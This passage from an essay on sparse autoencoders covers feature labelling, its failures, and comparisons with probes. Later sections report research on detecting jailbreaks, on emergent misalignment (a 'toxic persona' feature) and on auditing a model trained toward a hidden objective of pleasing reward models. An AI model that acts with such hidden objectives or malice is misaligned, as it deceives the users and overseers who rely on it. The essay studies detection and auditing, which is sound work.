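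They prove that this dictionary is unique if every combination of $K$ concepts occurs in the inputs at freely varying strengths. No other exact dictionary of the same size can represent every input with $K$ active entries, and any smaller one needs at least $2K$ active entries for some inputs. They illustrate the idea with a person who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk. The word "sidewalktree" would save this person effort, but describing a tree on its own would then take "sidewalktree" and another word meaning "no sidewalk".

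The entry for formal French is a word of this kind. The four toy sentences don't meet the theorem's conditions, because formal French occurs at only one strength, but the entry would still lower the sparsity penalty if the strengths varied. For an activation of (2, 0.5), the original two entries need coefficients of 2 and 0.5, a total of 2.5. The entry for formal French with a coefficient of 1.12 and the one for language with a coefficient of 1 give the same activation for a total of 2.12. The theorem compares dictionaries by their size and by the number of active entries. Two entries are active in both cases, so by the theorem's standard the entry for formal French is wasteful, because it makes the dictionary larger without reducing the number of active entries.

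Real SAEs usually have fewer entries than the network has concepts, and they rebuild activations imperfectly. Peng and colleagues prove that such an SAE still recovers the commonest concepts, if its sparsity level is right and its error is close to the lowest possible. A dictionary with $m$ entries recovers concept $i$ whenever

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the concept is present, $T(m)$ is the sum of these probabilities for all concepts beyond the $m$ commonest, and $C$ is a constant. The guarantee is weak. If a concept's probability falls with the square of its rank, a dictionary of 10,000 entries is certain to recover only on the order of 100 concepts, though simulated SAEs recovered many more.

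This theory would explain why dictionaries disagree, since it predicts that they share the most common concepts and differ in the rest. Peng and colleagues tested it on their two embedding models. About 70% of the entries in dictionaries of size 4,096 had a counterpart in every one of five larger dictionaries, up to 131,072 entries. The 26–59% overlap between dictionaries trained on different texts is higher than that of principal component analysis, which had a median overlap of 1% and never exceeded 15%. The theory also predicts that broad features which disappear as dictionaries grow should reappear in still larger ones, as a feature for words beginning with "a" did. That feature also stopped disappearing when the smaller SAEs could have as many active entries as the largest, so its disappearance was at least partly due to the sparsity level.

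These tests don't yet settle the matter. Peng and colleagues varied the dictionary's size and its training text but never changed only the seed, and an embedding model's output may differ from the inner layers of a language model. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data with true directions, and most of their SAEs still missed them. This is consistent with the theorem, since those SAEs left about a third of the variance unexplained, while the true directions would have explained nearly all of it. With a real network, no one knows the lowest possible error, so a researcher can't tell whether the theorem applies.

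If atomic features exist, they could still be familiar to people. Peng and colleagues found about 11,000 matching features in the largest dictionaries of their two models, including ones for trade tariffs and for comments in source code. They suggest that people and networks may arrive at the same concepts because both need economical descriptions, and they note that nearly all languages have words for things like "river" and "knee". On this view, a human category in a dictionary would be a genuine discovery about the network. But people everywhere would need a word for "knee" anyway, because they all have knees. The two models also learned from human writing, and Peng and colleagues trained both dictionaries on the same texts, so the matching features may reflect the people who wrote the texts as much as any general need for economy.

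## Does naming the features bring human categories back?

The features in a trained dictionary have no names until someone describes them. The descriptions use human language, so they could bring back the human categories that the researcher avoided by training the dictionary without labels.

### How a feature gets its label

The usual procedure predates the large dictionaries. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), where they had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which have far too many features for people to read through.

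The researcher first runs a large body of text through the model, records how active the feature is on each token, and keeps a few excerpts, mostly those with the highest values. These excerpts leave out most weak activations and every kind of input that the text doesn't contain. If the text includes no Welsh, a feature for Welsh will seem never to activate, and researchers call such features "dead".

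A language model, the explainer, then reads the excerpts with the activations marked and writes a short description, such as "references to coffee". Anything that doesn't fit in a phrase is lost, including most of the variation in activation strength between excerpts. OpenAI's summary of the work mentions a more serious case, a neuron that represents a single concept that people have no word for. The explainer would still produce a phrase for it.

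To score the description, a language model receives the description and new text, but not the true activations, and predicts how active the feature will be on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. In the toy network of French and English sentences, the labels "French", "Romance language" and "not English" all fitted the first feature. New text containing Spanish and German would show which is right. But the score doesn't measure what the feature does to the model's output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might make the next word start with a capital letter, or it might count sentences, and the label "full stops" would get the same score in both cases.

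### What a score of 0.7 leaves out

Let $a$ be the feature's actual activation on a token and $s$ the activation predicted from its label. If $r$ is the correlation between them, then even after the most favourable rescaling of the predictions, the remaining error has a variance of

$$(1 - r^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(a)$$

A label that scores 0.7 therefore accounts for 0.7², or 49%, of the variance in the feature's activations and leaves 51% unexplained. Even a score of 0.8, which Bills and colleagues treated as a good explanation, accounts for only 64%.

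Very different labels can have the same score. Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 10,000 tokens, always at the same strength. A label that picks out 49 of those 100 tokens and no others has a correlation of about 0.7 with the feature. A label that picks out all 100, plus 104 tokens on which the feature is inactive, also has a correlation of about 0.7. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether a label is much too narrow or much too broad.

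The 51% is also the label's error by Buzsáki's measure, which in a network is the part of the activation that the label doesn't explain. The theta dispute had no such number, but researchers can calculate one for every feature in a dictionary. The 51% includes both the label's omissions and the mistakes of the language model that makes the predictions.

### One neuron with several meanings

The excerpts can mislead even a careful reader. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied single neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, the ones that most strongly activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of particular songs, which suggested that the neuron stood for song titles or for that form of question. But among sentences from Wikipedia, the same neuron was most active on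 historical events introduced by a date, and among sentences from novels, it was most active on characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

Neuron 221 was not unusual, since Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four collections of text. They also showed annotators the top ten sentences for random directions in BERT's activation space. Both annotators saw a pattern in 82% of these sets, compared with 80% of the sets for real neurons and 14% of sets of ten sentences drawn at random. A clear pattern among the top sentences is therefore very weak evidence that the network uses the direction. Similarly, readable features turn up in networks with random weights.

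Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to geometry. The four collections occupy separate regions of the activation space, and sentences close together in this space tend to be alike. The sentences that extend furthest in any direction are often neighbours, so they often share something an annotator can name. The annotators also contributed to the illusion, with one reporting 40 patterns in 25 directions and another reporting 23 in 40.

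BERT also had some directions that kept their meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked pairs of a neuron and a common word. In about 2% of these pairs, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation increased, and this held in all four collections of text. They recommend testing every interpretation on more than one collection. Their results concern neurons and use a single activation per sentence, so they don't apply directly to SAE features, which are active on far fewer inputs. But SAE features are also usually labeled using only one collection.

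### Testing the labels with the best scores

Most of the labels produced by Bills and colleagues scored poorly, and only a little over 1,000 neurons had a label that scored at least 0.8. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of these high-scoring labels in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. For each label, they collected sentences containing words or phrases that fit it, and other sentences containing words that activated the neuron. Only 64% of the expressions that fit a label activated its neuron, and only 50% of those that activated a neuron fit its label. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

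Among the 300 labels, the original score did not predict accuracy on the new test (the correlation was −0.1). This is partly because all the scores lay between 0.8 and 1, which leaves little room for a correlation. The new test was also stricter, because it counted any activation above zero, while the original score mostly reflects strong activations.

Huang and colleagues also show how a wrong label can get a perfect score. Bills and colleagues calculated each score from ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about half of what it covers, but the error affects the score only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance of this is

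$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^5 \approx 0.005$$

and the wrong label gets a perfect score 99.5% of the time.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons have the effects their labels suggest. Given "The year after 2023 is", a model should continue with 2024. If certain neurons really represent the year, then giving them the values they had for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers chose neurons for such swaps in three ways: by their labels, at random, and by how closely their measured activations followed the relevant words. On most tasks, the neurons chosen by label did no better than the random ones, while those chosen by measured activation did much better. So the activations contained useful information that was missing from the labels.

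Some of the loss comes from the ambiguity of language. More than 30% of the labels by Bills and colleagues contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could refer to all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. Huang and colleagues suggest writing explanations in a formal language with fixed meanings, such as a programming language. But they tested single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things and so can't be described well by a short phrase. SAEs are supposed to solve this problem, so their labels should be more accurate.

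### Coffee and coffins

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested labels on SAE features in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. They used published SAEs for the language model Llama 3.1 8B, with about 32,000 features for each of its 32 layers. Many features fitted their labels. One in layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", was active on words for coffee in English, German and Japanese, and strengthening it made the model name coffee as its favourite drink.

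A feature in layer 29 had the label "references to coffee". It was active on the token "coff", which occurs in both "coffee shop" and "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model continued with "coffin". When they suppressed the feature, the model wrote about a casket instead. The scene stayed the same and only the word changed, so the feature seems to represent a string of letters. A feature labelled "Morocco" was likewise active on "morsel" and "morals".

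The mistake probably comes from the procedure itself. Suppose a feature is equally active on "coffee" and "coffin", and "coffee" is 50 times as common. Ten excerpts drawn at random from its activations will all contain "coffee" rather than "coffin" 82% of the time, so the explainer usually gets no examples of "coffin". The label "coffee" will also score extremely well, because it accounts for about 50/51, or 98%, of the variance, which is a correlation of 0.99. The missing 2% comes entirely from "coffin". A label can therefore be wrong even when it leaves little variance unexplained, because errors on rare inputs barely change the total.

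Other labels failed in different ways. A feature labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active after phrases such as "cup of", even when the cup contained poison. Another, labelled as referring to climate change, was active on more than 96% of all tokens. Three features in different layers were all labelled "references to coffee", but they responded to different text and had different effects on the output.

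Labels were also a poor guide to the differences between features. Layer 18 has five features with labels about coffee, including one for cafés and one for coffee's cultural significance. Ronge and colleagues wrote ten terms to suit each label and measured how active all five features were on them. The feature with the matching label was the most active on only two of the five lists. The explainer had drawn distinctions between the features from differences in its excerpts, but the features' activity didn't match those distinctions.

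Ronge and colleagues say that the examples they selected aren't a representative sample, so the results don't show how common such errors are. They also quote a warning from Anthropic's own researchers that weak activations may hide additional meanings. The excerpts with the strongest activations are the least likely to reveal those meanings.

### Labels based on a feature's effects

A label can instead describe what a feature does to the output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of label in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. A language model ends its computation by multiplying the last activation by a matrix $W_U$, which gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. One of their methods applies this step directly to a feature's direction $v$:

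$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v)$$

LayerNorm is a rescaling that the model normally applies before the matrix. The tokens with the highest values in $w$ are the ones the feature promotes most, and an explainer turns a list of these tokens into a label. Another method strengthens the feature while the model reads 32 random passages and records which tokens' scores change most.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested how well labels describe the inputs that activate a feature and the feature's effects on output. In the input test, a language model used the label to write some sentences that should activate the feature and others that should not. In the output test, a language model was given the label and three sets of text, one generated with that feature strengthened and two with other features strengthened, and had to pick out the first. Labels based on activating inputs generally did better on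 the input test, and labels based on effects generally did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Combining the two kinds of label generally worked best.

They then compared the two labels for 100 features, using only labels that had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, the effect label named a broader concept than the input label, and for another 23 the labels described different aspects that made sense together. For example, one feature is active on text about business competition and promotes words about war. Together, its labels suggest expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither label would convey alone. For the remaining 13 features, the two labels had no clear relation. So a label can pass a reasonable test and still leave out either what activates a feature or what effect the feature has.

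The new labels also corrected an omission in the usual procedure. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that a public database listed as dead and wrote prompts based on the features' effects. These prompts activated 62% of the features from the model's main stream of activations and 9% of those from its MLP layers. Many of these features had seemed dead only because the sample lacked the right text.

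However, effect labels depend even more directly on human vocabulary. They can describe only features whose effects show up in particular tokens, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues expect them to work poorly for features that represent a token's position in the text. The explainer still has to summarise the tokens in a phrase.

### Does "interpretable" mean "already familiar"?

Researchers usually present the features that they can describe. OpenAI reported in 2023 that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and that GPT-4 failed to explain many interesting ones. Ronge and colleagues object that published work on SAEs tends to show the clearest features without saying what share of the dictionary they represent. A reader who sees only the clearest features will conclude that the network's categories are much like our own, even if most of its features are hard to describe.

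Some researchers go further and use human categories to search the dictionary. Chlapanis and colleagues compared people's associations for abstract nouns with those of language models, and searched the SAE features of Gemma models for ones that track categories such as "sensorimotor" and "social". They found some, and strengthening them made the models produce more associations of that kind. This is good evidence that the models have something like these categories. But the search was outside-in because the categories came from psychology, even though the features came from a dictionary trained without labels.

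Benchmarks for comparing whole dictionaries can build in the same preference. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability as how closely features align with concepts that people have annotated, and applies this definition to SAEs for two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2. Annotators had marked which attributes each picture shows, such as a bird's striped belly. For each attribute, the method searches for a feature, or a small group of features, that is active on the same pictures. The match depends only on whether a feature is active, not on how strongly.

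Features that are active on the right pictures might be responding to something else in them, such as the background. Klotz and colleagues therefore made pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute. If the belly changes from plain to striped, the features matched with "striped" should switch on and those matched with "plain" should switch off. Larger dictionaries gave better matches but tended to do worse on this second test, so Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

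The annotations have an advantage. Of the measures that Klotz and colleagues compared, only their own two, which use the annotations, reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. But they define a feature as interpretable only if its category was already annotated, so a feature for anything else can't raise the score, however important it is to the network.

The toy network shows how much the result depends on the list. Its two-entry SAE finds language and tone, while its three-entry SAE has separate features for formal French, informal French and formal English. If annotators mark each sentence for "French" and "formal", both dictionaries match these labels perfectly. In the three-entry dictionary, two features together cover the French sentences and two cover the formal ones. These groups also switch on and off correctly when only the language or only the tone changes.

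If the annotators add "formal French" to their list, the three-entry dictionary still matches perfectly, because it has a feature for that concept. The two-entry dictionary scores only 0.67 on it, because each of its features is active on two sentences and only one of them is formal French. The dictionary that merges language and tone now scores higher, although the network has not changed and represents them separately.

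The prediction scores of Bills and colleagues are less restrictive, because a phrase only has to let a language model predict the activations. "Words containing the letters c-o-f-f" is such a phrase, although hardly anyone would have thought of it as a category beforehand. So "interpretable" can also mean "describable", which covers far more than the familiar categories. In practice, the explainer still tends to produce familiar ones, such as "coffee" when the activations matched a string of letters.

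### Does a name cancel the advantage?

One argument that naming the features brings human categories back is that hardly anyone works with the columns of numbers. Researchers and their readers work with a word such as "coffee", which a language model trained on human writing chose because it fitted a few excerpts. The result is then much the same as if someone had searched for coffee from the start. In Poeppel and Adolfi's "implementation sandwich", a psychological idea comes both before and after the physiology, and naming the features keeps the one that comes after. The theta dispute seems to support this argument, because starting from the brain didn't free researchers from familiar words.

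Naming a feature doesn't change it. The encoder computes the same activation for a given text, whatever the feature is called. Ronge and colleagues could discover the coffins by giving the model a sentence about a funeral, and could replace "coffee" with a better description without retraining anything.

This reply needs a qualification, because a probe also stays fixed once trained. Peiris could propose a new name for the "desperation" direction in Claude, just as Ronge and colleagues could for the coffee feature. The word "coffee" played no part in training the SAE, so the feature is just as good if that name is wrong. But for a probe or a contrastive direction, the researcher used the category to choose the examples. Renaming the mixed direction (2, 1) "formal French" describes it accurately but doesn't separate language from tone, so the researcher has to collect new examples and start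 again. An SAE can produce the same mixed direction, but it does so because of its sparsity penalty rather than the name.

The two positions are partly about different things, as the coffee feature in layer 29 shows:

| | Example | Effect of the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The feature | A direction in layer 29 and the text that activates it | None |
| The label | "References to coffee" | The label is false, but anyone with access to the SAE can test and replace it |
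| A later claim | "If this feature is inactive, the text isn't about coffee" | The claim may be false, and it stays false after someone corrects the label |

The reply is right about the feature and mostly right about the label. The corrected label doesn't have to be a familiar category. For example, "the letters c-o-f-f" uses ordinary words to describe a category that came from the network's activations.

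The case against naming is strongest when later claims rely on the name. Suppose a company uses the layer 29 feature to detect conversations about coffee. The detector will also flag conversations about funerals, and correcting the label won't fix that. The reply shows only that people can find a wrong name if they look. With millions of features, nobody will check most labels by hand, and the automatic scores can miss the kind of error that Ronge and colleagues found. Barez and colleagues report growing demands that interpretability research make falsifiable claims. For a label, this would mean stating which inputs should activate the feature, which shouldn't, and what should happen when someone suppresses it.

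Selection is a more serious problem for the reply, whose central point is that a feature's boundaries exist before its name does. This is true of any one dictionary, but researchers train many dictionaries and keep the ones that score well. If the score measures how easily people can describe the features, or how well the features match annotations, then human categories influence which boundaries researchers keep. Someone who follows Klotz and colleagues' advice to choose a moderate size is letting a list of annotated attributes influence how finely the next dictionary divides the network's activations. To ensure that the boundaries come before the names, a researcher would have to settle the dictionary's size and sparsity before looking at any labels.

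## What happens when both approaches are given the same problem?

In 2025 several groups tested probes, contrastive directions and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same tasks. When the researchers chose the target concept beforehand, the outside-in methods nearly always scored higher. SAEs have looked more useful when researchers didn't know what to look for, but few studies of that kind compared them with strong alternatives.

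### Probes built from dictionary features

A probe can take an SAE's features as input instead of the activation itself. This adds no information, because the encoder computes the features from the activation, but the probe might learn faster. If one dictionary entry lies close to the concept, the probe only has to find that entry instead of weighing thousands of numbers, which should help when examples are few or their class labels are unreliable.

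Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for this advantage in 113 yes-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on a front page. They took activations from the language model Gemma 2 9B at the final token of each text and ran them through published SAEs. They kept the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic probe on those. They compared this probe with a logistic probe on the full activation and four other standard classifiers. They scored each by AUC, the probability of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 for guessing).

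Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to choose a method for each task, then tested whether adding SAE probes to the options improved test scores. Picking the best of many SAE probes after seeing the test results would have overstated their performance. With up to 1,024 training examples per task, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes lowered the average score slightly. SAE probes also brought no meaningful improvement with as few as two examples, or when one class made up only 5% of the data. In a direct comparison with logistic regression, they did no better when up to half of the training labels were wrong.

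They often did worse when the test texts were of a different kind from the training texts. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", a feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after translation into French. The feature responded mainly to the English expression and was not active on the French phrase at all.

An earlier study at Anthropic had reported a small advantage for SAE probes. The study used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text instead of its value at the final token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of tasks on which SAE probes performed better rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they then gave the ordinary probes a learned way of combining tokens, so more than half of the apparent advantage had come from using a weak baseline.

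### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in 2025 on a task of more practical importance, recognising when a user wants help with something harmful. The task was difficult because the requests took unfamiliar forms. The training examples included some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals), and the test examples included different ones. The researchers also made harmless requests look harmful, for instance by asking only how many words a dangerous instruction contained.

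Ordinary linear probes on Gemma 2 9B were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. A probe using a single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 features did well on new examples of the familiar kinds but clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Smith and colleagues suspected that the SAE's training data contained too little conversation, so they trained it further on chats, which closed only about half of the gap with the ordinary probes.

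Another of their tests helps to explain the rest. They trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations, and these also did significantly worse than probes on the originals. If $e$ is the part of an activation that the SAE fails to rebuild, and $d_i$ is the direction of its $i$-th entry, then the score of any linear probe $w$, leaving out its constant, is

$$w^\top h = \sum_i z_i\,(w^\top d_i) + w^\top e$$

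The sum is a weighted mixture of features, and the last term is information the SAE discarded. The result suggests that this discarded information included some of what the probes needed.

Smith and colleagues gave SAE research a lower priority, partly because of these results and similar ones from other groups. They still expected SAEs to be helpful for exploring unexplained behaviour.

### Steering toward a named concept

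*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting and steering 500 concepts in two sizes of Gemma 2. The concepts came from the published labels of SAE features, so the SAE's dictionary supposedly had an entry for each. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 training texts that expressed it, and the researchers added 72 that did not. The detection test also included texts in which a related word had a different sense.

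For steering, the researchers strengthened a direction while the model followed an ordinary instruction. A language model then rated the answer from 0 to 2 for containing the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean, which is 3 divided by the sum of the reciprocals. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single zero brings the score to zero, so a fluent answer that ignores the concept earns nothing. These are the averages over both models and two layers of each:

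| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, an inexpensive form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
| Direction trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature with the concept as its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
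| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

The two SAE rows use the same dictionaries. Choosing the feature by its performance on the training texts, instead of by its label, closed about nine tenths of the detection gap between SAEs and the difference of means. In many cases the dictionary evidently had a feature that could detect the concept, but a different one had the matching label. This limits what the test can show about dictionaries, because a feature that responds to the letters "coff" but is labelled "coffee" will score badly at detecting coffee even though the fault is in the label. Wu and colleagues accept that the poor scores partly reflect how SAE features are labelled. Still, a classifier that only counted words did almost as well as the features chosen by performance.

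Linear probes were among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. A change to the toy network shows how this can happen. Suppose language still adds (2, 0) to the activation, but formality adds (1, 1) instead of (0, 1). Formal French is then (3, 1), informal French (2, 0), formal English (1, 1) and informal English (0, 0). The probe that separates the languages by the widest margin has weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second number cancels formality. But adding (1, −1) to formal English gives (2, 0), which is informal French, so steering with the probe's direction removes the formality as well as changing the language. Steering with the difference of means, (2, 0), changes only the language.

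### Better labels, better steering

In a rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) suspected the labels were at fault and replaced them with tags people had attached to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. A feature became a candidate for the tag "baseball", for example, if it was active on a large enough share of the tokens in posts with that tag and rarely active elsewhere. They dropped rare tags, as well as features with little apparent effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches from each forum.

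On the AxBench steering test, features chosen this way came close to LoRA's published score for several of the forums, though they still scored below prompting. A random sample of features with their usual labels did about as badly as Wu and colleagues had reported. Jørgensen and Hansen also tried choosing features only by the posts that activated them, without checking each feature's effect, and steering worked nearly as well. So for these features, a good description of a feature's inputs also predicted its effect fairly well, which earlier tests of labels had often failed to find.

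The comparison with LoRA favours Jørgensen and Hansen's method, because Wu and colleagues had measured LoRA on a different list of concepts. The Stack Exchange tags may be easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept the tags that their dictionary matched best, but someone who needs to steer toward a particular concept can't swap it for an easier one. The improvement came from labelled human categories. Jørgensen and Hansen describe an SAE as "a set of linear probes without known labels", and their method uses these categories to supply the labels.

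### When the more faithful method loses

All these tests started with a category that a person or a language model had described, and scored methods on how well they reproduced it. Supervised methods train on examples of exactly that category, while an SAE can reproduce it only if the way it divides the activations happens to match.

In the original toy network, a probe can detect the arbitrary category "French or formal" with an AUC of 1. The SAE has no feature for this category. The language feature alone has coefficients of 2, 2 and 0 on the three positive sentences and 0 on the negative one, so its AUC is 0.83, counting the tie as half. The probe beats the SAE feature in this test, although the SAE describes the network correctly and the category is the researcher's invention. A score on a named target therefore measures how well a method detects that target, but not whether the method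 is free from imposed categories.

Smith and colleagues raise the possibility that their model does not represent harmful intent as a basic concept, in which case the SAE could be working as intended while the probe combines many concepts. Alternatively, the model may have the concept and the SAE may have missed it. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. In either case, the probe is the better choice for catching harmful requests.

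However, a low score is not evidence of faithfulness either. We know the network's structure in the toy example, but in a real network an SAE may score low because it has found the network's own categories, or because it has found neither those nor ours. Even on the artificial data that Korznikov and colleagues built, most SAEs missed the true directions. The information lost in the DeepMind experiment is also evidence against the first explanation, since a dictionary of the network's own categories should preserve what the network represents.

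### Known and unknown concepts

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) offer a way to reconcile the disappointing results with continued interest in SAEs. They distinguish tasks by whether the concept is an input, as when someone asks for a detector of happy tweets, or an output, as when someone asks what makes people click on headlines. They argue that SAEs are especially powerful when the concept is an output, even if SAEs are less effective for acting on a concept that someone has already chosen. Three of the researchers later worked on the theory of atomic features.

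"Unknown" here means that the researcher can't specify beforehand which concept answers the question, though they may already understand the concept itself. For example, everyone knows what surprise is, but finding that it predicts clicks would still be a discovery.

In the headline study, Movva and others in the group trained an SAE on embeddings of whole texts, selected the features that best predicted the number of clicks, and had a language model describe those features. Each description became a hypothesis, for example that headlines mentioning a certain topic get more clicks. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word patterns or asking a language model for ideas, and human raters found them more helpful. This is the strongest evidence for the proposal, because the other methods were given the same open-ended task.

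In Peng and colleagues' other main example, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a close relative of SAEs to study how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it" and the second in "rabbit". As soon as the model had finished the first line, features for words rhyming with "it" and for "rabbit" were active. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme before starting the second line, and interventions confirmed it. A probe for "rabbit" could have found the same thing, but only if someone had thought to test for that word at the end of the first line.

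The distinction also explains why bad labels do less damage in a search. Once researchers have a hypothesis about headlines, they can mark every headline for the concept directly and check whether the concept predicts clicks. They no longer need the feature, so its mistakes don't affect the result. Detection and steering rely on the feature itself, so its mistakes become errors in the final product.

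Two cases from the probing studies are a harder test of the claim. Using SAE features, Smith and colleagues found that their harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether a text ended in a bracket, which they hadn't been looking for. A probe could therefore have succeeded without detecting harm. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar difference in a set of texts written by people and by ChatGPT. A feature active mostly on full stops separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop.

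But Kantamneni and colleagues then ran their ordinary logistic probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and saw that it responded most strongly to punctuation, which revealed the same unknown flaw. Supervised methods can therefore also produce some discoveries when researchers examine what a probe has learned and not only its score. SAEs had practical advantages, since their features already had descriptions and could separate several independent flaws that a single probe would merge.

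### Two searches for a bad character

Training a language model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, can make it malicious in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. In 2025, a group at OpenAI and another at Anthropic used opposite approaches to study what changes inside the model when this happens.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used an SAE in *Persona features control emergent misalignment* to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after the harmful training. They listed the features whose activity had risen most, and steered with them to find which ones changed how malicious the answers were. They named the feature with the strongest effect "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it in the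 retrained model reduced the misalignment.

In *Persona vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) started with named traits, mainly evil, sycophancy and the tendency to invent facts. Given a trait's name and a short description, a language model wrote pairs of instructions, one encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it, along with questions likely to reveal it. The contrastive direction between answers given under the two kinds of instruction represented the trait. When the researchers trained models on flawed data, the shift along each direction correlated strongly (0.76 to 0.97) with how much of the trait the model then showed. Shifts along one trait's direction also correlated with other traits, though less strongly, so the changes linked to the three traits weren't fully separate.

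The two groups had to make different assumptions. Chen and colleagues assumed that the relevant change was one of the traits they had named, and that a model instructed to act evil uses the same direction as a model that has become malicious through training. The correlations support the second assumption, but they can't reveal a trait that nobody named. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest SAEs as a complement. Wang and colleagues assumed that their dictionary contained the relevant features and that the important ones would become more active. They also needed a definition of misaligned answers to decide which features mattered, but they didn't need to guess that fictional villains were involved.

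These results don't show whether the two groups found the same direction, because OpenAI studied GPT-4o while Anthropic's team studied smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families, and an angle between directions from different activation spaces has no meaning. But both groups found a direction that is associated with malicious characters, grows stronger during harmful training, and produces malicious answers when strengthened. This agreement supports both results, since only one of the groups had chosen the category in advance. A direct test would apply both methods to one model and measure the cosine between the two directions.

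### Auditing a model for a hidden objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to give whatever answers it believed reward models would score highly, even when users wouldn't want them. Reward models are the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The training documents described 52 invented scoring preferences, including one for chocolate in recipes. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model in a contest.

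Three of the teams had the model's weights and its training data, and all three found the objective. Between them, they used SAE features, prompts meant to provoke odd behaviour and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective. The teams didn't know the objective beforehand, and SAEs contributed to the search. But the successful teams also had the documents that described the invented preferences, so we can't tell from their success how much the SAEs added. Measuring that would require giving two groups of similar teams the same data and only one group an SAE. Smith and colleagues count auditing among the signs of promise for SAEs, which seems about as strong a claim as this exercise supports.

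### Concepts that image generators leave out

Image generators are known for a few failures, such as hands with six fingers, because people happened to notice them. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for such failures without a list. They took real images with captions and had four generators, including two versions of Stable Diffusion, produce new images from the captions. They ran the real and generated images through the vision model DINOv2 and an archetypal SAE with 32,000 entries, whose entries stay close to real activations. For each feature $k$, they compared the average strength $\xi_k$ in generated images $x'$ with that in real images $x$:

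$$\delta(k) = \sigma\big(\mathbb{E}[\xi_k(x')] - \mathbb{E}[\xi_k(x)]\big)$$

A $\delta$ of 0.5 means the concept is equally strong in both sets. Bohacek and colleagues called a concept suppressed if $\delta$ was below 0.1 and exaggerated if it was above 0.9. The suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents. The exaggerated ones included palm trees and wooden backgrounds.

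These are unknown concepts in Peng and colleagues' sense. Everyone recognises a bird feeder, but hardly anyone would have put one on a list of things to test, and white space is even easier to overlook. Researchers could use a supervised detector to confirm each result afterwards, but not to discover these concepts in the first place.

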